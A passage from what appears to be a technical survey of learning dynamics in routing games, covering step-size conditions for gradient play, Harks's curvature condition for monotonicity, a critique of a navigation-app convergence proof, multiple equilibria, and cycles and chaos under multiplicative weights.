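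In the two-road game with ten players, μ is 1 and L is 11, so the condition requires a step below 2/121, or about 0.017. The true limit is eleven times larger. At the recommended step of 1/121, halving the differences between players would take about 84 rounds, compared with four at a step of 1/6. The condition is this strict because it must also hold for games where gradient steps move the state sideways as well as toward the equilibrium. In a two-player game with gradients μx + βy and μy − βx and no limits on x and y, each round multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by exactly 1 − 2αμ + α²L², where L² = μ² + β². This factor is below 1 only when α < 2μ/L², so no larger limit would be safe for all games.

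*First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) uses the same step condition to compute bidders' equilibria, and also bounds a state's distance from equilibrium. If a trial step of size 1 would move the state by at most β, the equilibrium is at most β(L + 1)/μ away. For the ten players, this bound is 12β.

Some games meet the condition only if some players' errors are given more weight than others'. Suppose player 2's traffic raises player 1's marginal cost three times as fast as player 1's own traffic does, while player 1 has no effect on player 2. This game isn't monotone, but player 2 will settle whatever player 1 does, and then player 1 will settle too. Giving player 2's squared error three times the weight of player 1's makes the game strongly monotone, and *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) proves the corresponding step bound for such weighted distances.

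Strong monotonicity can also come from the players' preferences. In Gentile and colleagues' model of route choice, a driver's cost is travel time plus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a preferred route. For impact-blind drivers, the size of this penalty can serve as μ. Impact-aware drivers also have strongly monotone gradients once there are enough of them. The paper then adds caps on road traffic. A central operator raises a price on any road whose traffic exceeds its cap, and the drivers include the price in their gradient steps. Convergence again needs a small step. As the effect of the caps shrinks to zero, the theorem's limit on the step size tends to μ/L², half the limit without caps.

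### When each player moves with some probability

The proof for simultaneous steps doesn't carry over directly to independent random updating, where player i takes a step with probability p_i and otherwise stays put. The proof relies on one player's progress making up for another's losses. Under random updating, the players who would make progress may seldom move, so the squared distance to equilibrium can rise on average.

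Weighting each player's squared error by 1/p_i solves the problem. Let

V(x) = Σ_i |x_i − x_i*|² / p_i,

and let x̂ be the state that would result if everyone moved. Player i's expected term in the next round is |x̂_i − x_i*|² + (1/p_i − 1)·|x_i − x_i*|², because the probability of moving cancels the weight. Adding up over the players, the expected value of V after the round is

V(x) − |x − x*|² + |x̂ − x*|².

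The drop in V therefore equals the drop in squared distance that a simultaneous round would have produced. If a simultaneous round multiplies squared distance by at most some r < 1, a random round multiplies V on average by at most 1 − p_min·(1 − r), where p_min is the smallest of the probabilities. V then tends to zero with probability one, so the players converge whenever the step is below 2μ/L².

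The guarantee is weaker by a factor of p_min. With ten players and a step of 0.1, a simultaneous round lowers the squared distance by at least 19%. If each player moves with probability one half, the guaranteed average fall is 9.5%. The argument uses only each player's own chance of moving, so the players' moves need not be independent. It also covers random order, in which one player moves per step and each p_i is 1/n.

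Lei, Shanbhag and colleagues (2017), in *On Synchronous, Asynchronous, and Randomized Best-Response schemes for computing equilibria*, reach a similar conclusion for damped best responses, where a penalty discourages players from moving far from their current choice. Their players can only estimate their costs by sampling. If the damped response shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed fraction, both simultaneous and randomised updating converge, though the bound on computation is worse for randomised updating. Their test for this property is strict, and on the two roads it holds only for two players, no matter how large the penalty.

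The slower guarantee doesn't mean that random updating is always worse. In the two-road game, the potential Ψ = D² + Σ_i d_i² from the previous section gives a sharper result. If each player moves independently with probability p, Ψ falls on average in every round as long as

α < 2 / (2 + p(n − 1)).

A player moving alone lowers Ψ whenever α is below 1, but players moving in the same round can raise it. A given pair moves together with probability p², so a lower p allows a larger step. Setting α = 1/2 recovers the earlier condition for full best responses, p < 2/(n − 1).

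| Ten players on two roads | Step sizes that guarantee convergence |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | below 0.18 |
| Each moves with probability 1/2 | below 0.31 |
| Each moves with probability 1/10 | below 0.69 |
| One at a time, fixed or random order | below 1 |

### A proof for navigation apps

Yang and colleagues use projected gradient steps to update the route probabilities that their navigation service recommends. In every round, roadside servers report the ratio of traffic to capacity on each road, and the user's phone computes the marginal costs from the standard road formula, t(1 + η(load/capacity)^ζ), where t is the travel time on an empty road and η and ζ are constants. The phone then takes a projected step without needing to know what the service has recommended to anyone else.

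The paper's two convergence propositions assume that each user's expected cost is smooth, and convex in that user's own probabilities. Under these assumptions, simultaneous updating converges to a Nash equilibrium, and independent random updating does so with probability one. Neither proposition includes a condition on the step size, but the proof of the first assumes that the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. This rules out a constant step such as 0.2, which produces a two-cycle with ten players.

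The first two stages of the proof establish that the projection never increases the distance to an equilibrium x*, and they are correct. The next stage expands the squared distance after a round:

|x' − x*|² ≤ |x − x*|² − 2αF(x)·(x − x*) + α²·|F(x)|².

Yang and colleagues drop the middle term on the grounds that F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ 0. The definition of an equilibrium gives F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0, where the gradients are taken at x* and not at the current state x. Monotonicity would then imply the inequality they need, since it makes F(x)·(x − x*) at least as large as F(x*)·(x − x*). Convexity in a player's own traffic implies only that player i's part of F(x)·(x − x*) is at least as large as what i would save by switching to x_i* now. That saving can be negative, because x_i* is the best reply to the others' equilibrium choices and not to their current ones.

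Even if the middle term can be dropped, the squared distance to x* can rise by at most α²·|F(x)|² per round, and these bounds have a finite sum, so the distance converges to some limit. The proof's conclusion that the state converges to x* would require this limit to be zero.

Matching pennies shows how this can go wrong. Two players each choose heads or tails; one wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability one half. Each player's expected cost is linear in their own probability, so it is smooth and convex. The game is even monotone, and F(x)·(x − x*) is exactly zero in every state. If u and v are the players' deviations from one half, a simultaneous step changes them to u + 2αv and v − 2αu, as long as both probabilities stay between 0 and 1. This step is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium,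 and it multiplies the players' squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 4α² each round.

With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the squares have a finite sum, as the proof requires. If the first player starts at 0.55 and the second at 0.5, their distance from the equilibrium grows from 0.05 to about 0.33 and levels off there. The players circle the equilibrium forever because the steps add up to infinity, but they move more and more slowly because the steps shrink. The total number of rounds played grows about 23-fold with each full turn.

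Matching pennies shows that smoothness and convexity don't guarantee convergence, but it isn't a routing game, so it doesn't show that drivers would behave this way. The standard remedy for circling is the extragradient method, which Gentile and colleagues use for charging electric cars. Each player takes a trial step, recalculates the gradient at the trial state, and then takes the real step from the original position using the new gradient. At a step size of 0.1, ordinary steps increase the distance to the equilibrium in matching pennies by about 2% per round, while extragradient steps reduce it by about 2%. But all players have to take the trial step together before any of them can take the real one.

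The assumption about step sizes has another problem, which does affect routing. Steps that shrink like 1/k² in round k also have squares with a finite sum, but the steps themselves have a finite sum too, so the players may stop short of equilibrium. Suppose the two-road game starts with five whole units on each road and the step in round k is 0.1/k². The loads stay balanced and the differences between players should disappear, but all the steps together shrink them by only about 16%. Every player ends up with about 0.92 of a unit on one road and 0.08 on the other, and could still cut its delay by about 0.09 by best-responding. Adding a constant to both delays gives them the form of the standard road formula without changing any step, so this is a counterexample within the paper's own model.

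The proof for random updating uses a similar argument and has the same gaps. It also treats each user separately, which requires F_i(x)·(x_i − x_i*) to be at least zero for every user. This condition fails even on the two roads. If the loads are 4 and 6, a user with 0.6 on the first road faces marginal costs of 4.6 and 6.4, and so moves further from an even split.

The last part of the proof for random-order updates tracks a user's expected squared distance from equilibrium plus a multiple of the sum of the squares of all remaining step sizes. Yang and colleagues argue that this quantity never rises, then write that each round multiplies it by at most γ, for some γ between 0 and 1 inclusive. They sum the powers of γ to get 1/(1 − γ), which is finite only if γ is below 1, but they never show that it is. When the step sizes shrink like 1/k or 1/k², no γ below 1 works, because the sum of the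 remaining squares shrinks more slowly than any geometric sequence.

### Conditions under which the result holds

Much of the result still holds under two additional assumptions. The first is that F(x)·(x − x*) is strictly positive in every state other than x*, as it is in a strictly monotone game. The second is that the steps add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/k. Keeping the middle term instead of dropping it then shows that α·F(x)·(x − x*) has a finite sum over all rounds. Since the steps have an infinite sum, F(x)·(x − x*) must come arbitrarily close to zero, so the state comes arbitrarily close to x*. The distance to x* also converges, so its limit is zero. For random updating, the weights 1/p_i make the same argument work on average, and a standard theorem on random sequences that tend to fall then gives convergence with probability one.

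When delays rise linearly with load, as when ζ = 1, no such repair is needed. The potential U exists, and any constant step below 2/L leads both the simultaneous and the random scheme to an equilibrium. Drivers who don't use the service don't affect this as long as their behaviour stays fixed, because they only add a constant to each road's delay. Yang and colleagues' first test network has linear delays. Their second uses ζ = 4, for which there is generally no potential, and whether the game is monotone depends on the number of players. Their simulations settle on both networks, but the proof doesn't explain why they do on the second.

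The paper derives convexity for ζ = 1 from an unnecessary condition, that no road lies on more than two of a user's routes, and warns that costs may not be convex on the second network, where this can fail. A user's cost is a sum over roads of y·c(y + s), where y is the user's own expected traffic on the road, s is everyone else's and c is the delay. The second derivative of each term with respect to y is 2c' + y·c'', which is nonnegative for the standard formula with ζ of at least 1. Harks uses the same criterion for general delay functions. Since y is a sum of the user's route probabilities, the total cost is convex in those probabilities however much the routes overlap. Every fixed point of the update is therefore an equilibrium of the model on both networks.

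But the model is in effect a splittable game, so its equilibrium need not be an equilibrium for drivers who each take one whole route. On two identical roads, both the splittable and unsplittable games have an equilibrium in which everyone chooses each road with probability one half. If the second road has an extra delay of 1.1, the model's equilibrium gives the first road a probability of 0.55. A driver who expects the other nine to use these probabilities faces an expected delay of 5.95 on the first road and 6.15 on the second, and so would rather always take the first. In the true mixed equilibrium, each driver takes the first road with a probability of about 0.561.

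The gap between the modeled delay and the average delay drivers experience is wider when delay is a curved function of load. If ten drivers each choose between two identical roads by coin toss, and the delay on each road is the fourth power of its load, the model computes a delay of 5⁴ = 625, but the drivers experience an average delay of about 1,340. With 1,000 drivers, the two figures differ by about 1%.

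## Which delay functions make splittable routing stable

When delay functions are nonlinear, games between selfish players who split their traffic generally have no potential function, so a convergence proof has to rely on monotonicity instead. Whether the game is monotone depends on the shape of the delay functions and the number of players.

Let f(x) be the delay on a link with load x. Harks proves that every splittable game with n players is monotone if each link's delay satisfies

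x·f''(x) ≤ (2 + 4/(n − 1))·f'(x)

at every load x. If a delay function violates this inequality, some n-player game with that delay is not monotone. Harks also assumes that f never falls as load rises and that x·f(x) is convex, which makes each player's cost convex in their own traffic. The inequality doesn't involve the players' routes, demands or destinations, so a designer can check it knowing only the roads and the number of players.

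Under the inequality, when the load on a road rises by 1%, the slope of its delay function can rise by at most about 6% with two players, 4% with three and little more than 2% with a hundred.

### Where the condition comes from

A player's marginal cost on a link depends only on the traffic on that link, so the test for monotonicity is a sum with one part per link. Take a link with load s on which player i has z_i units, and suppose the players change their traffic there by small amounts u_i, which add up to U. Player i's marginal cost, f(s) + z_i·f'(s), then changes by

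f'(s)·U + f'(s)·u_i + f''(s)·z_i·U.

Multiplying each player's change by u_i and adding up gives the link's part of the test:

f'(s)·(Σu_i² + U²) + f''(s)·U·Σ z_i·u_i.

The game is monotone if this expression is never negative on any link. The first term is never negative, but with convex delays the second is negative when the total load rises while the players who carry most of it withdraw traffic. The delay function gets steeper as the load rises, which raises the largest players' marginal costs most and gives them a reason to withdraw further.

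To find the worst case, scale the changes so that U = 1 and let r be the largest withdrawal by any player. The sum Σ z_i·u_i is lowest, at −s·r, when the withdrawing player carries all the traffic on the link. The sum Σu_i² is lowest when the other n − 1 players share the increase equally, each adding (1 + r)/(n − 1). The link then passes the test as long as

s·f''(s)/f'(s) ≤ [r² + (1 + r)²/(n − 1) + 1]/r.

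The right-hand side is smallest at r = 1, where it equals 2 + 4/(n − 1).

### Which delays pass

For a power of the load, f(x) = x^d, we have x·f''(x) = (d − 1)·f'(x), so the condition becomes d ≤ 3 + 4/(n − 1).

| Players | Limit on x·f''/f' | Highest power that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.44 | 3.44 |
| 100 | 2.04 | 3.04 |

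Multiplying a delay function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't affect whether it meets the stability condition, and a sum of functions that meet the condition also meets it. Polynomials of degree up to three with nonnegative coefficients therefore meet it for any number of players.

Parts of this were already known. Orda and colleagues noted in 1993 that their test for a unique equilibrium works for two users up to degree seven but fails from degree eight on. The calculation in Altman and colleagues' 2002 uniqueness proof holds for powers below 3 + 4/(n − 1). Harks extends this bound to delays that aren't powers and proves that it cannot be relaxed.

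The standard road formula comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads. With its usual constants it is

t·(1 + 0.15·(load/capacity)⁴),

where t is the travel time on the empty road. Only the fourth power matters for the condition, so these roads pass for at most five players. With up to five, the game is strictly monotone in the players' link flows, and the repaired version of Yang and colleagues' proof then covers gradient steps that shrink like 1/k. It doesn't justify a constant step, because the formula's zero slope on an empty road means that the game need not be strongly monotone.

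Traffic from outside the game makes the condition easier to meet. If the players account for s of the total load L on a road, the worst-case condition becomes s·f''(L) ≤ (2 + 4/(n − 1))·f'(L). With fourth-power delays, this holds for any number of players as long as the players never make up more than two thirds of the traffic on any road.

In the simplest queueing model, a data link with capacity C and load x has delay 1/(C − x). The slope of this delay grows without limit as x approaches C, so the inequality holds only for loads up to three quarters of capacity with two players, and up to half with very many. But Orda and colleagues show that two players have a unique equilibrium on such links if their combined demand is below the capacity of every link. Their proof weights each player's gradient by the other player's demand.

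### Drifting towards the cheapest routes

Harks connects the condition to the Frank–Wolfe rule, in which each player's split x moves continuously, at the rate y − x, towards y, the split with the lowest total cost at the current marginal costs. The split y usually puts all of the player's traffic on one route.

Chen, Kizilkale and Arcak (2024), in *Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities with Best Response Dynamics*, prove that this process approaches the set of equilibria from any starting point if the game is monotone. Their proof tracks the gap V = F(x)·(x − y), the total amount that players expect to save by moving to their targets. V is zero only at an equilibrium. As the state moves, V changes at the rate

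−V − (y − x)·DF(x)(y − x),

where DF(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the marginal costs. Monotonicity means that the last product is never negative, so V at least halves every 0.7 units of time. No potential is necessary. In one of their examples, traffic lights make the flow on one road delay another, which rules out a potential, and the flows spiral in to an even split over three routes.

The target y can jump from one route to another when two routes are almost equally good. Regularised Frank–Wolfe dynamics avoid this by adding a penalty of (η/2)·|y|² to what each player minimises, so the target changes smoothly. Under Harks's condition, these dynamics converge from any starting point to a single rest point for every positive η. In the ten-player game with an extra delay of 1.1 on the second road, each player's rest point with η = 1 puts 0.546 units on the first road, slightly less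 than the 0.55 at the Nash equilibrium.

These theorems hold in continuous time, but real players revise in steps. Suppose the ten players on two identical roads all have the same split, and each moves a tenth of the way to the target every round. Without a penalty, the target is always the whole unit on the cheaper road, so they overshoot and end up alternating between 0.526 and 0.474 of a unit on the first road. With the penalty, they settle only if the fraction they move each round is below 2η/(η + 11). This limit is one sixth for η = 1 and less than 2% for η = 0.1, so a rest point closer to the Nash equilibrium requires smaller steps.

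Steps that shrink over time can also work. In *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (2021), Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues prove that fictitious play converges in nonatomic games with a potential or with monotone costs. In fictitious play, players respond to the average of all past rounds, so each new round moves the average less.

### An unstable game with three players

Harks also proves a converse for any family of delays closed under scaling and adding constants. If one delay in the family violates the condition, some n-player game with delays from the family has an unstable rest point for some penalty η.

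The simplest example has three players and three links, each with delay κ + x⁶/6, where κ is about 0.82. With three players, routing is stable only for powers up to five, so six is the lowest degree that fails. Each player has 0.98 units on a home link and 0.01 on each of the other two, so every link carries 1. A player can only shift traffic between its home link and a detour that uses both of the others, so taking a small amount off the home link adds the same amount to each of the other two. The penalty is η = 0.03.

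Suppose all three players shift a small amount θ to the detour. Each link loses θ from its main user and gains 2θ from the other two, so its load rises by θ. On the home link, the rising load adds θ to the player's marginal cost, the player's own withdrawal subtracts θ, and the steeper slope adds 5θ for each of the 0.98 units still there, for a net rise of 4.9θ. The marginal cost of the detour rises by only 2.05θ on each of its two links, or 4.1θ. Because the home link's marginal cost rises more than the detour's, everyone shifts more traffic to the detour. A small shared deviation doubles about every 0.09 units of time until the players reach the limits of what they can change.

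With fifth-power delays of the same slope, the home link's marginal cost would rise by 3.92θ and the detour's by 4.08θ, so the players would move back. A larger penalty also stabilises the sixth-power game. If κ changes to keep the rest point in the same place, the deviation dies out once η exceeds 4/15.

Harks obtains the same instability on networks of one-way links without loops. So with six or more players, there is a network whose roads all have fourth-power delay functions and which has an unstable rest point.

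### Why a game that fails the condition can still be stable

If the delay functions fail the condition, some game with those delays is unstable, but others may still be stable. The worst case needs one player to carry almost all the traffic on a link. With six players and fourth-power delays, for example, Harks's construction is unstable only if each player carries more than 95% of the traffic on their home link.

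If all players have equal shares on a link, z_i = s/n and the troublesome term becomes f''(s)·s·U²/n, which is never negative when delays are convex. Orda and colleagues prove that players with the same demand, origin and destination have equal flows at equilibrium on any network. Near such an equilibrium, the gradients therefore push deviations back for any power, and small enough gradient steps converge to it.

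The shares can be unequal. If no player has more than a fraction ε of the traffic on a link, Σz_i² is at most ε·s², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the link passes the test if s·f''(s) ≤ (2/√ε)·f'(s). With fourth-power delays, the link passes for any number of players as long as none of them carries more than four ninths of its traffic.

The game with ten players on two identical roads is monotone when the delays are fourth powers, even though ten is twice the number of players the condition allows. Each player has only one unit of traffic, so a single player can make up nearly all the traffic on a road only if that road carries little more than one unit. The other road then carries almost nine units, where the delay is about 700 times as steep, and its part of the sum easily outweighs the negative part.

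Harks also finds that on parallel links, if every player can use every link, any rest point of the regularised dynamics at which all players use all links is locally stable, with no limit on the curvature of the delay functions. Adding up the marginal costs of all n players on a link gives n·f(s) + s·f'(s), which depends only on the total load s and never falls as s rises. Close to the rest point, the total loads therefore settle regardless of how they are divided among the players. Once they have settled, each player's marginal cost on a link rises with their own load at slope f'(s), so their remaining deviation dies out as well. Harks shows that the game can still fail to be monotone, even on two parallel links, in which case the distance to the rest point can grow for a while before it shrinks. The theorem doesn't cover players who start far from the rest point or leave some links unused.

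### Very many players

As the number of players grows, the highest power that always passes falls to three, yet a nonatomic game is monotone for any delays that never fall as load rises. These results are consistent because a game with a million players may still have one firm that carries nearly all the traffic on some road, whereas no player in a nonatomic game is large. When no player has more than 1% of a link's traffic (ε = 0.01), the bound 2/√ε is 20, so the link passes for powers up to 21.

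Equilibria also approach the nonatomic one as the players get smaller. Suppose each of n players controls an equal share of ten units of traffic, and the second road has an extra delay of 1.1. At equilibrium, the first road carries 5.5 units with ten players and about 5.545 with a hundred, compared with 5.55 in the nonatomic game. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* proves this kind of convergence for parallel links even when players differ in size and have individual limits on their traffic on each link. When delays are strictly increasing and convex, the loads at any sequence of equilibria approach the nonatomic loads, even if some of the finite games have several equilibria.

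### Games with several equilibria

If F is strictly monotone, there is at most one equilibrium. If x and y were two different equilibria, F(x)·(y − x) and F(y)·(x − y) would both be at least zero, and adding them would give (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity. Harks shows that the curvature condition is also necessary for uniqueness. If a family of delays is closed under scaling and adding constants and includes one that violates the condition, some n-player game with delays from the family has at least two equilibria. In the proof, each equilibrium has an index, usually +1 or −1, and the indices must add up to 1. A delay that violates the condition can be used to build a game with an equilibrium of index −1, so that game must have other equilibria.

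In a variant of the three-player game, three towns form a triangle, and each of three firms ships 0.99 units between a different pair of them, splitting its shipment between the direct road and the route through the third town. Each road has delay 0.7933 + x⁶/6, where x is its total traffic in both directions. There is no penalty, so rest points are Nash equilibria. There are three equilibria in which all firms send the same amount by the indirect route, and that amount is 0, 0.01 or about 0.09.

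| Sent by each firm through the third town | Load on each road | Each firm's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.09 | 1.08 | 1.14 |

The middle equilibrium is unstable. When the firms start with equal splits and take small gradient steps together, they converge to using only the direct roads if each starts by sending less than 0.01 the long way, and to sending 0.09 the long way if each starts above 0.01. Every firm's delay is about 21% higher in the second case, so predicting the outcome requires knowing the starting point as well as the equilibria. Multiple equilibria also rule out any proof that relies on two runs always getting closer together, as the joint spectral radius method does, because runs that start at different equilibria stay where they are.

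The earliest examples of multiple equilibria used less ordinary delays. Orda and colleagues gave a four-node network with two equilibria in 1993, but its two users had different cost functions on the same link. *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique* (Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues) gave the first examples in which all players face the same delays. In one example, two players send about 1,425 and 285 units across a four-node network with links between every pair of nodes. On two of the links, the slope of the delay jumps from 0.17 to 0.55 at a load of about 599. Harks's condition for two players would allow the slope to rise by only about 1% between loads of 599 and 600. The equilibria are very close together. From one to the other, the larger player moves 8 of its 425 units off the direct link, the smaller player moves 5 onto it, and neither player's total delay changes by more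 than 0.4%.

Some networks have a unique equilibrium however steep the delays are. Bhaskar and colleagues show that with two players, the equilibrium is always unique exactly when the network doesn't contain that four-node pattern, even in a form where longer paths replace some of its links. With three or more types of player, who differ in demand, origin or destination, it is always unique only in networks made of bundles of separate paths that meet one another at single nodes. This extends a uniqueness result in Richman and Shimkin's *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing* (2007). The triangle of towns doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes one-way links and the towns' roads carry traffic both ways.

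*Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) gives a similar guarantee based on the players' options. Each player divides a fixed total among the links, subject to caps on the total on each group of links, and the caps show diminishing returns as a group gets larger. The equilibrium is then unique for any number of players and any strictly increasing convex delays, even if these differ between players. Parallel links are the simplest case. Under these constraints, a unit taken off one link adds one unit in total to the others, whereas in the triangle a unit taken off the direct road adds a unit to each of two other roads.

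## Large crowds and fixed learning rates: convergence, cycles and chaos

The curvature condition in the previous section matters only when some players are large. In the nonatomic game, a potential exists for every delay function that never falls as load rises, so whether drivers settle depends mainly on how strongly they react to each round's delays.

### The Beckmann potential

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten introduced this potential in the 1950s:

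V = Σ_e ∫₀^(f_e) c_e(u) du,

where f_e is the load on link e. It is the continuous version of Rosenthal's Φ. If a small amount δ of traffic moves from route P to route Q, V changes by δ times the delay on Q minus the delay on P. At a minimum of V, therefore, nobody uses a route that is slower than another one open to them, so the state is a Wardrop equilibrium. The converse also holds. When delays never fall as load rises, V is convex, so a state from which no small shift of traffic lowers V is a global minimum. Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, state the result for any number of groups of drivers with their own origins and destinations: the Wardrop equilibria are exactly the minimisers of V.

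For ten units of traffic on the two identical roads, V is (x² + (10 − x)²)/2 when x units take the first road. It falls from 50 when all the traffic takes one road to 25 when the traffic splits evenly. Total delay is twice V here, so the equilibrium also minimizes total delay, and any average delay above 5 comes from the drivers' failure to settle.

Krichene and colleagues also prove that in the nonatomic game, where each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, actual loads equal expected loads with probability one if drivers choose routes randomly and independently. This removes the gap between a cost of 5 and an expected cost of 5.5 that ten coin-tossing players face.

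### Multiplicative weights

Most results on large crowds concern multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, a rule that all drivers apply simultaneously. Each driver has a probability for every route. After each round, the driver multiplies each route's probability by exp(−η · delay), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a driver takes the first road with probability 0.6, the delays are 6 and 4, and η is 0.2. The weights become 0.6·e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.181 and 0.4·e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.180, so the new probabilities are about 0.501 and 0.499. As with a projected gradient step, only the difference between the delays matters. The rule needs no projection, though, because multiplying a probability by a positive factor never makes it negative. However, a route with probability zero stays at zero.

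Projected gradient descent and multiplicative weights both choose the probabilities that minimise the expected delay, based on the delays just observed, plus a penalty for moving away from the current probabilities. Projected gradient descent uses the squared distance as the penalty. Multiplicative weights uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which rises steeply as a probability is pushed close to zero.

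When η is tiny, the process is close to the replicator dynamics, a continuous process in which the share of drivers on a route grows at a rate equal to the average delay minus that route's delay. If all drivers share an origin and destination, V falls along this path at a rate equal to the amount of traffic times the variance of the drivers' delays, so it stops falling only when all routes in use are equally fast.

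### What no-regret learning guarantees

A learning rule is no-regret, as in Nadav's result for split traffic, if the average delay of a driver who uses it ends up no higher than the best fixed route would have given, whatever the other drivers do. Any excess over that route's average delay is the driver's regret. Multiplicative weights is no-regret when the learning rate shrinks suitably over time.

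In *Routing Without Regret*, Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) study nonatomic games in which all drivers use no-regret rules, though not necessarily the same ones. With linear delays, the time-average flow approaches equilibrium. Total delay is a convex function of the loads, so the total delay of the average flow is at most the average of the daily totals. If regret is at most ε, that average exceeds the average delay of the best fixed route by at most ε. Because delays are linear, a route's average delay equals its delay at the average loads. The average flow is therefore within ε of an equilibrium, meaning that drivers' average delay exceeds that of the fastest routes by at most ε.

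For other delay functions, Blum and colleagues prove a similar result with an error that grows with the steepest slope. They also show that the flow is close to equilibrium on all but a small fraction of days. The guaranteed convergence is slow, though real learners may be far quicker. With one unit of traffic on two identical roads whose delay equals their load, the theorem and the standard regret bounds together require on the order of a trillion days, ignoring constants, to ensure that nine days in ten are within 0.1 of equilibrium.

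Some dependence on the slope is unavoidable. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between two roads. The first has no delay up to a load of 1/3 and a delay of 1 beyond it, and the second has the same jump at 2/3. At the only equilibrium, exactly one third of the traffic takes the first road and two thirds take the second, and nobody is delayed. No-regret drivers may instead oscillate, with each road jammed on about half the days. Each driver is then delayed on about half the days, which is no worse than staying on one road, so regret is small although no day is near equilibrium.

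Chen and Lu (2016) point out in *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* that a guarantee about most days also allows a large disruption at any later time, because the days far from equilibrium need not come early.

### Rates that shrink

Krichene and colleagues prove that the state, not just its time average, converges to the set of equilibria for a class of rules that includes multiplicative weights. The learning rates must fall to zero but add up to infinity. Rates of 1/√k in round k qualify, although the proof by Yang and colleagues for navigation apps excludes them because their squares add up to infinity. The delay functions must never decrease and must have bounded slopes, and every driver must see the delays on all their possible routes, including the ones they did not take. The proof treats the rule as an approximation of the replicator dynamics that gets better as the rates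 shrink.

Chen and Lu prove that the state converges to approximate equilibria under mirror descent, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights and gradient descent. Different drivers may use different rates. The proof treats all the drivers' updates together as a single descent on the convex potential, and it requires delay functions with bounded slopes. Small gradient steps work for linear delays for the same reason, and the argument fails in the same way when the steps are too large.

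### A fixed rate on two roads

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study a crowd that keeps a fixed rate on two roads whose delays are proportional to their loads. If x is the share of drivers on the first road and all drivers use the same probabilities, the next round's share is

x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b))).

Here b is the share of traffic on the first road at equilibrium, and a is the product of the learning rate, the amount of traffic and the sum of the two roads' slopes. For ten units on the two identical roads, a = 20η and b = 1/2. In each row of the table, six units start on the first road.

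| Rate η | First road after 1, 2 and 3 rounds | Long run | Average delay in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.76, 5.57, 5.43 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5.01, 5.00, 5.00 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4.52, 5.24, 4.88 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3.56, 7.00, 2.40 | alternates between 1.45 and 8.55 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 1.69, 9.94, 0.08 | alternates between 0.07 and 9.93 | 9.9 |

Near equilibrium, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1 − a·b(1 − b). This factor reaches −1 at a = 2/(b(1 − b)). For identical roads, this means a = 8, which corresponds to a learning rate of 0.4. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for identical roads, every starting share strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the equilibrium when a is at most 8. Above 8, all but countably many starting shares lead to the same two-cycle. The limit of 0.4 is twice the limit on gradient steps for impact-blind drivers, because near an even split, multiplicative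 weights moves half as much traffic at the same learning rate.

More traffic has the same effect as a higher learning rate. With η fixed at 0.2, the crowd settles if there are at most 20 units of traffic. At 25 units, a is 10, as in the fourth row, and the first road's load alternates between 14% and 86% of the total. Chotibut and colleagues call the threshold, here 20 units, the system's carrying capacity. Enough traffic will exceed the threshold however small the rate is, and as traffic grows further, the average delay approaches twice the equilibrium delay, the worst possible outcome.

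The time-average flow still converges to the equilibrium flow. The logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes by −a(x − b) each round, so its total change over many rounds is −a times the sum of the deviations x − b. Chotibut and colleagues show that the share x eventually stays within an interval that excludes 0 and 1, so the total change is bounded. The average deviation therefore tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

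At a learning rate η of 0.5, the drivers' average delay is 7.5, whereas a driver who always took the same road would average 5. This regret of 2.5 per round can persist because a fixed rate doesn't make regret vanish. Krichene and colleagues' bound then only guarantees that long-run regret is at most η/8 times the square of the largest possible delay, which is 6.25 here.

A shrinking learning rate eventually falls below the threshold, but this may take a long time. With 1,000 units of traffic on the two roads, the threshold is 0.004, and a rate of 1/√k doesn't reach it until round 62,500, which is 171 years of daily commuting. If traffic also grows, the rate can stay above the threshold forever.

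Krichene and colleagues avoid the long wait by dividing all delays by the largest possible one. With this scaling, the threshold for the two identical roads is 4 for any amount of traffic, and the usual rates are below it from the first round. But drivers must know the largest possible delay. Also, the busier the network can get, the less they react to each extra minute.

### Chaos on unequal roads

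If the two roads differ, the two-cycle is only the first stage of more complicated behavior. Suppose the delay is half the load on the first road and one and a half times the load on the second. With ten units of traffic, the equilibrium puts 7.5 units on the first road and 2.5 on the second, and it becomes unstable at a learning rate of about 0.53.

At a learning rate of 1.2, the load on the first road can follow a three-cycle, going from about 4.2 to almost 10, then to 8.3 and back to 4.2. The average is 7.5, as the theorem on time averages requires. The three-cycle is unstable, and small differences in the starting point grow quickly. A crowd that starts with 4.20 units on the first road has 2.6 there after six rounds, while one that starts with 4.22 has 4.8.

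Li and Yorke proved that if a continuous map of an interval has a three-cycle, it also has cycles of every other length and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths follow no repeating pattern. Any two of these paths come arbitrarily close together again and again but never stay close. The theorem is often summarised as "period three implies chaos". Chotibut and colleagues prove that for every unequal pair of roads, enough traffic produces a three-cycle and hence chaos in this sense. They extend the result to more than two roads, polynomial delays and games with a large finite number of players.

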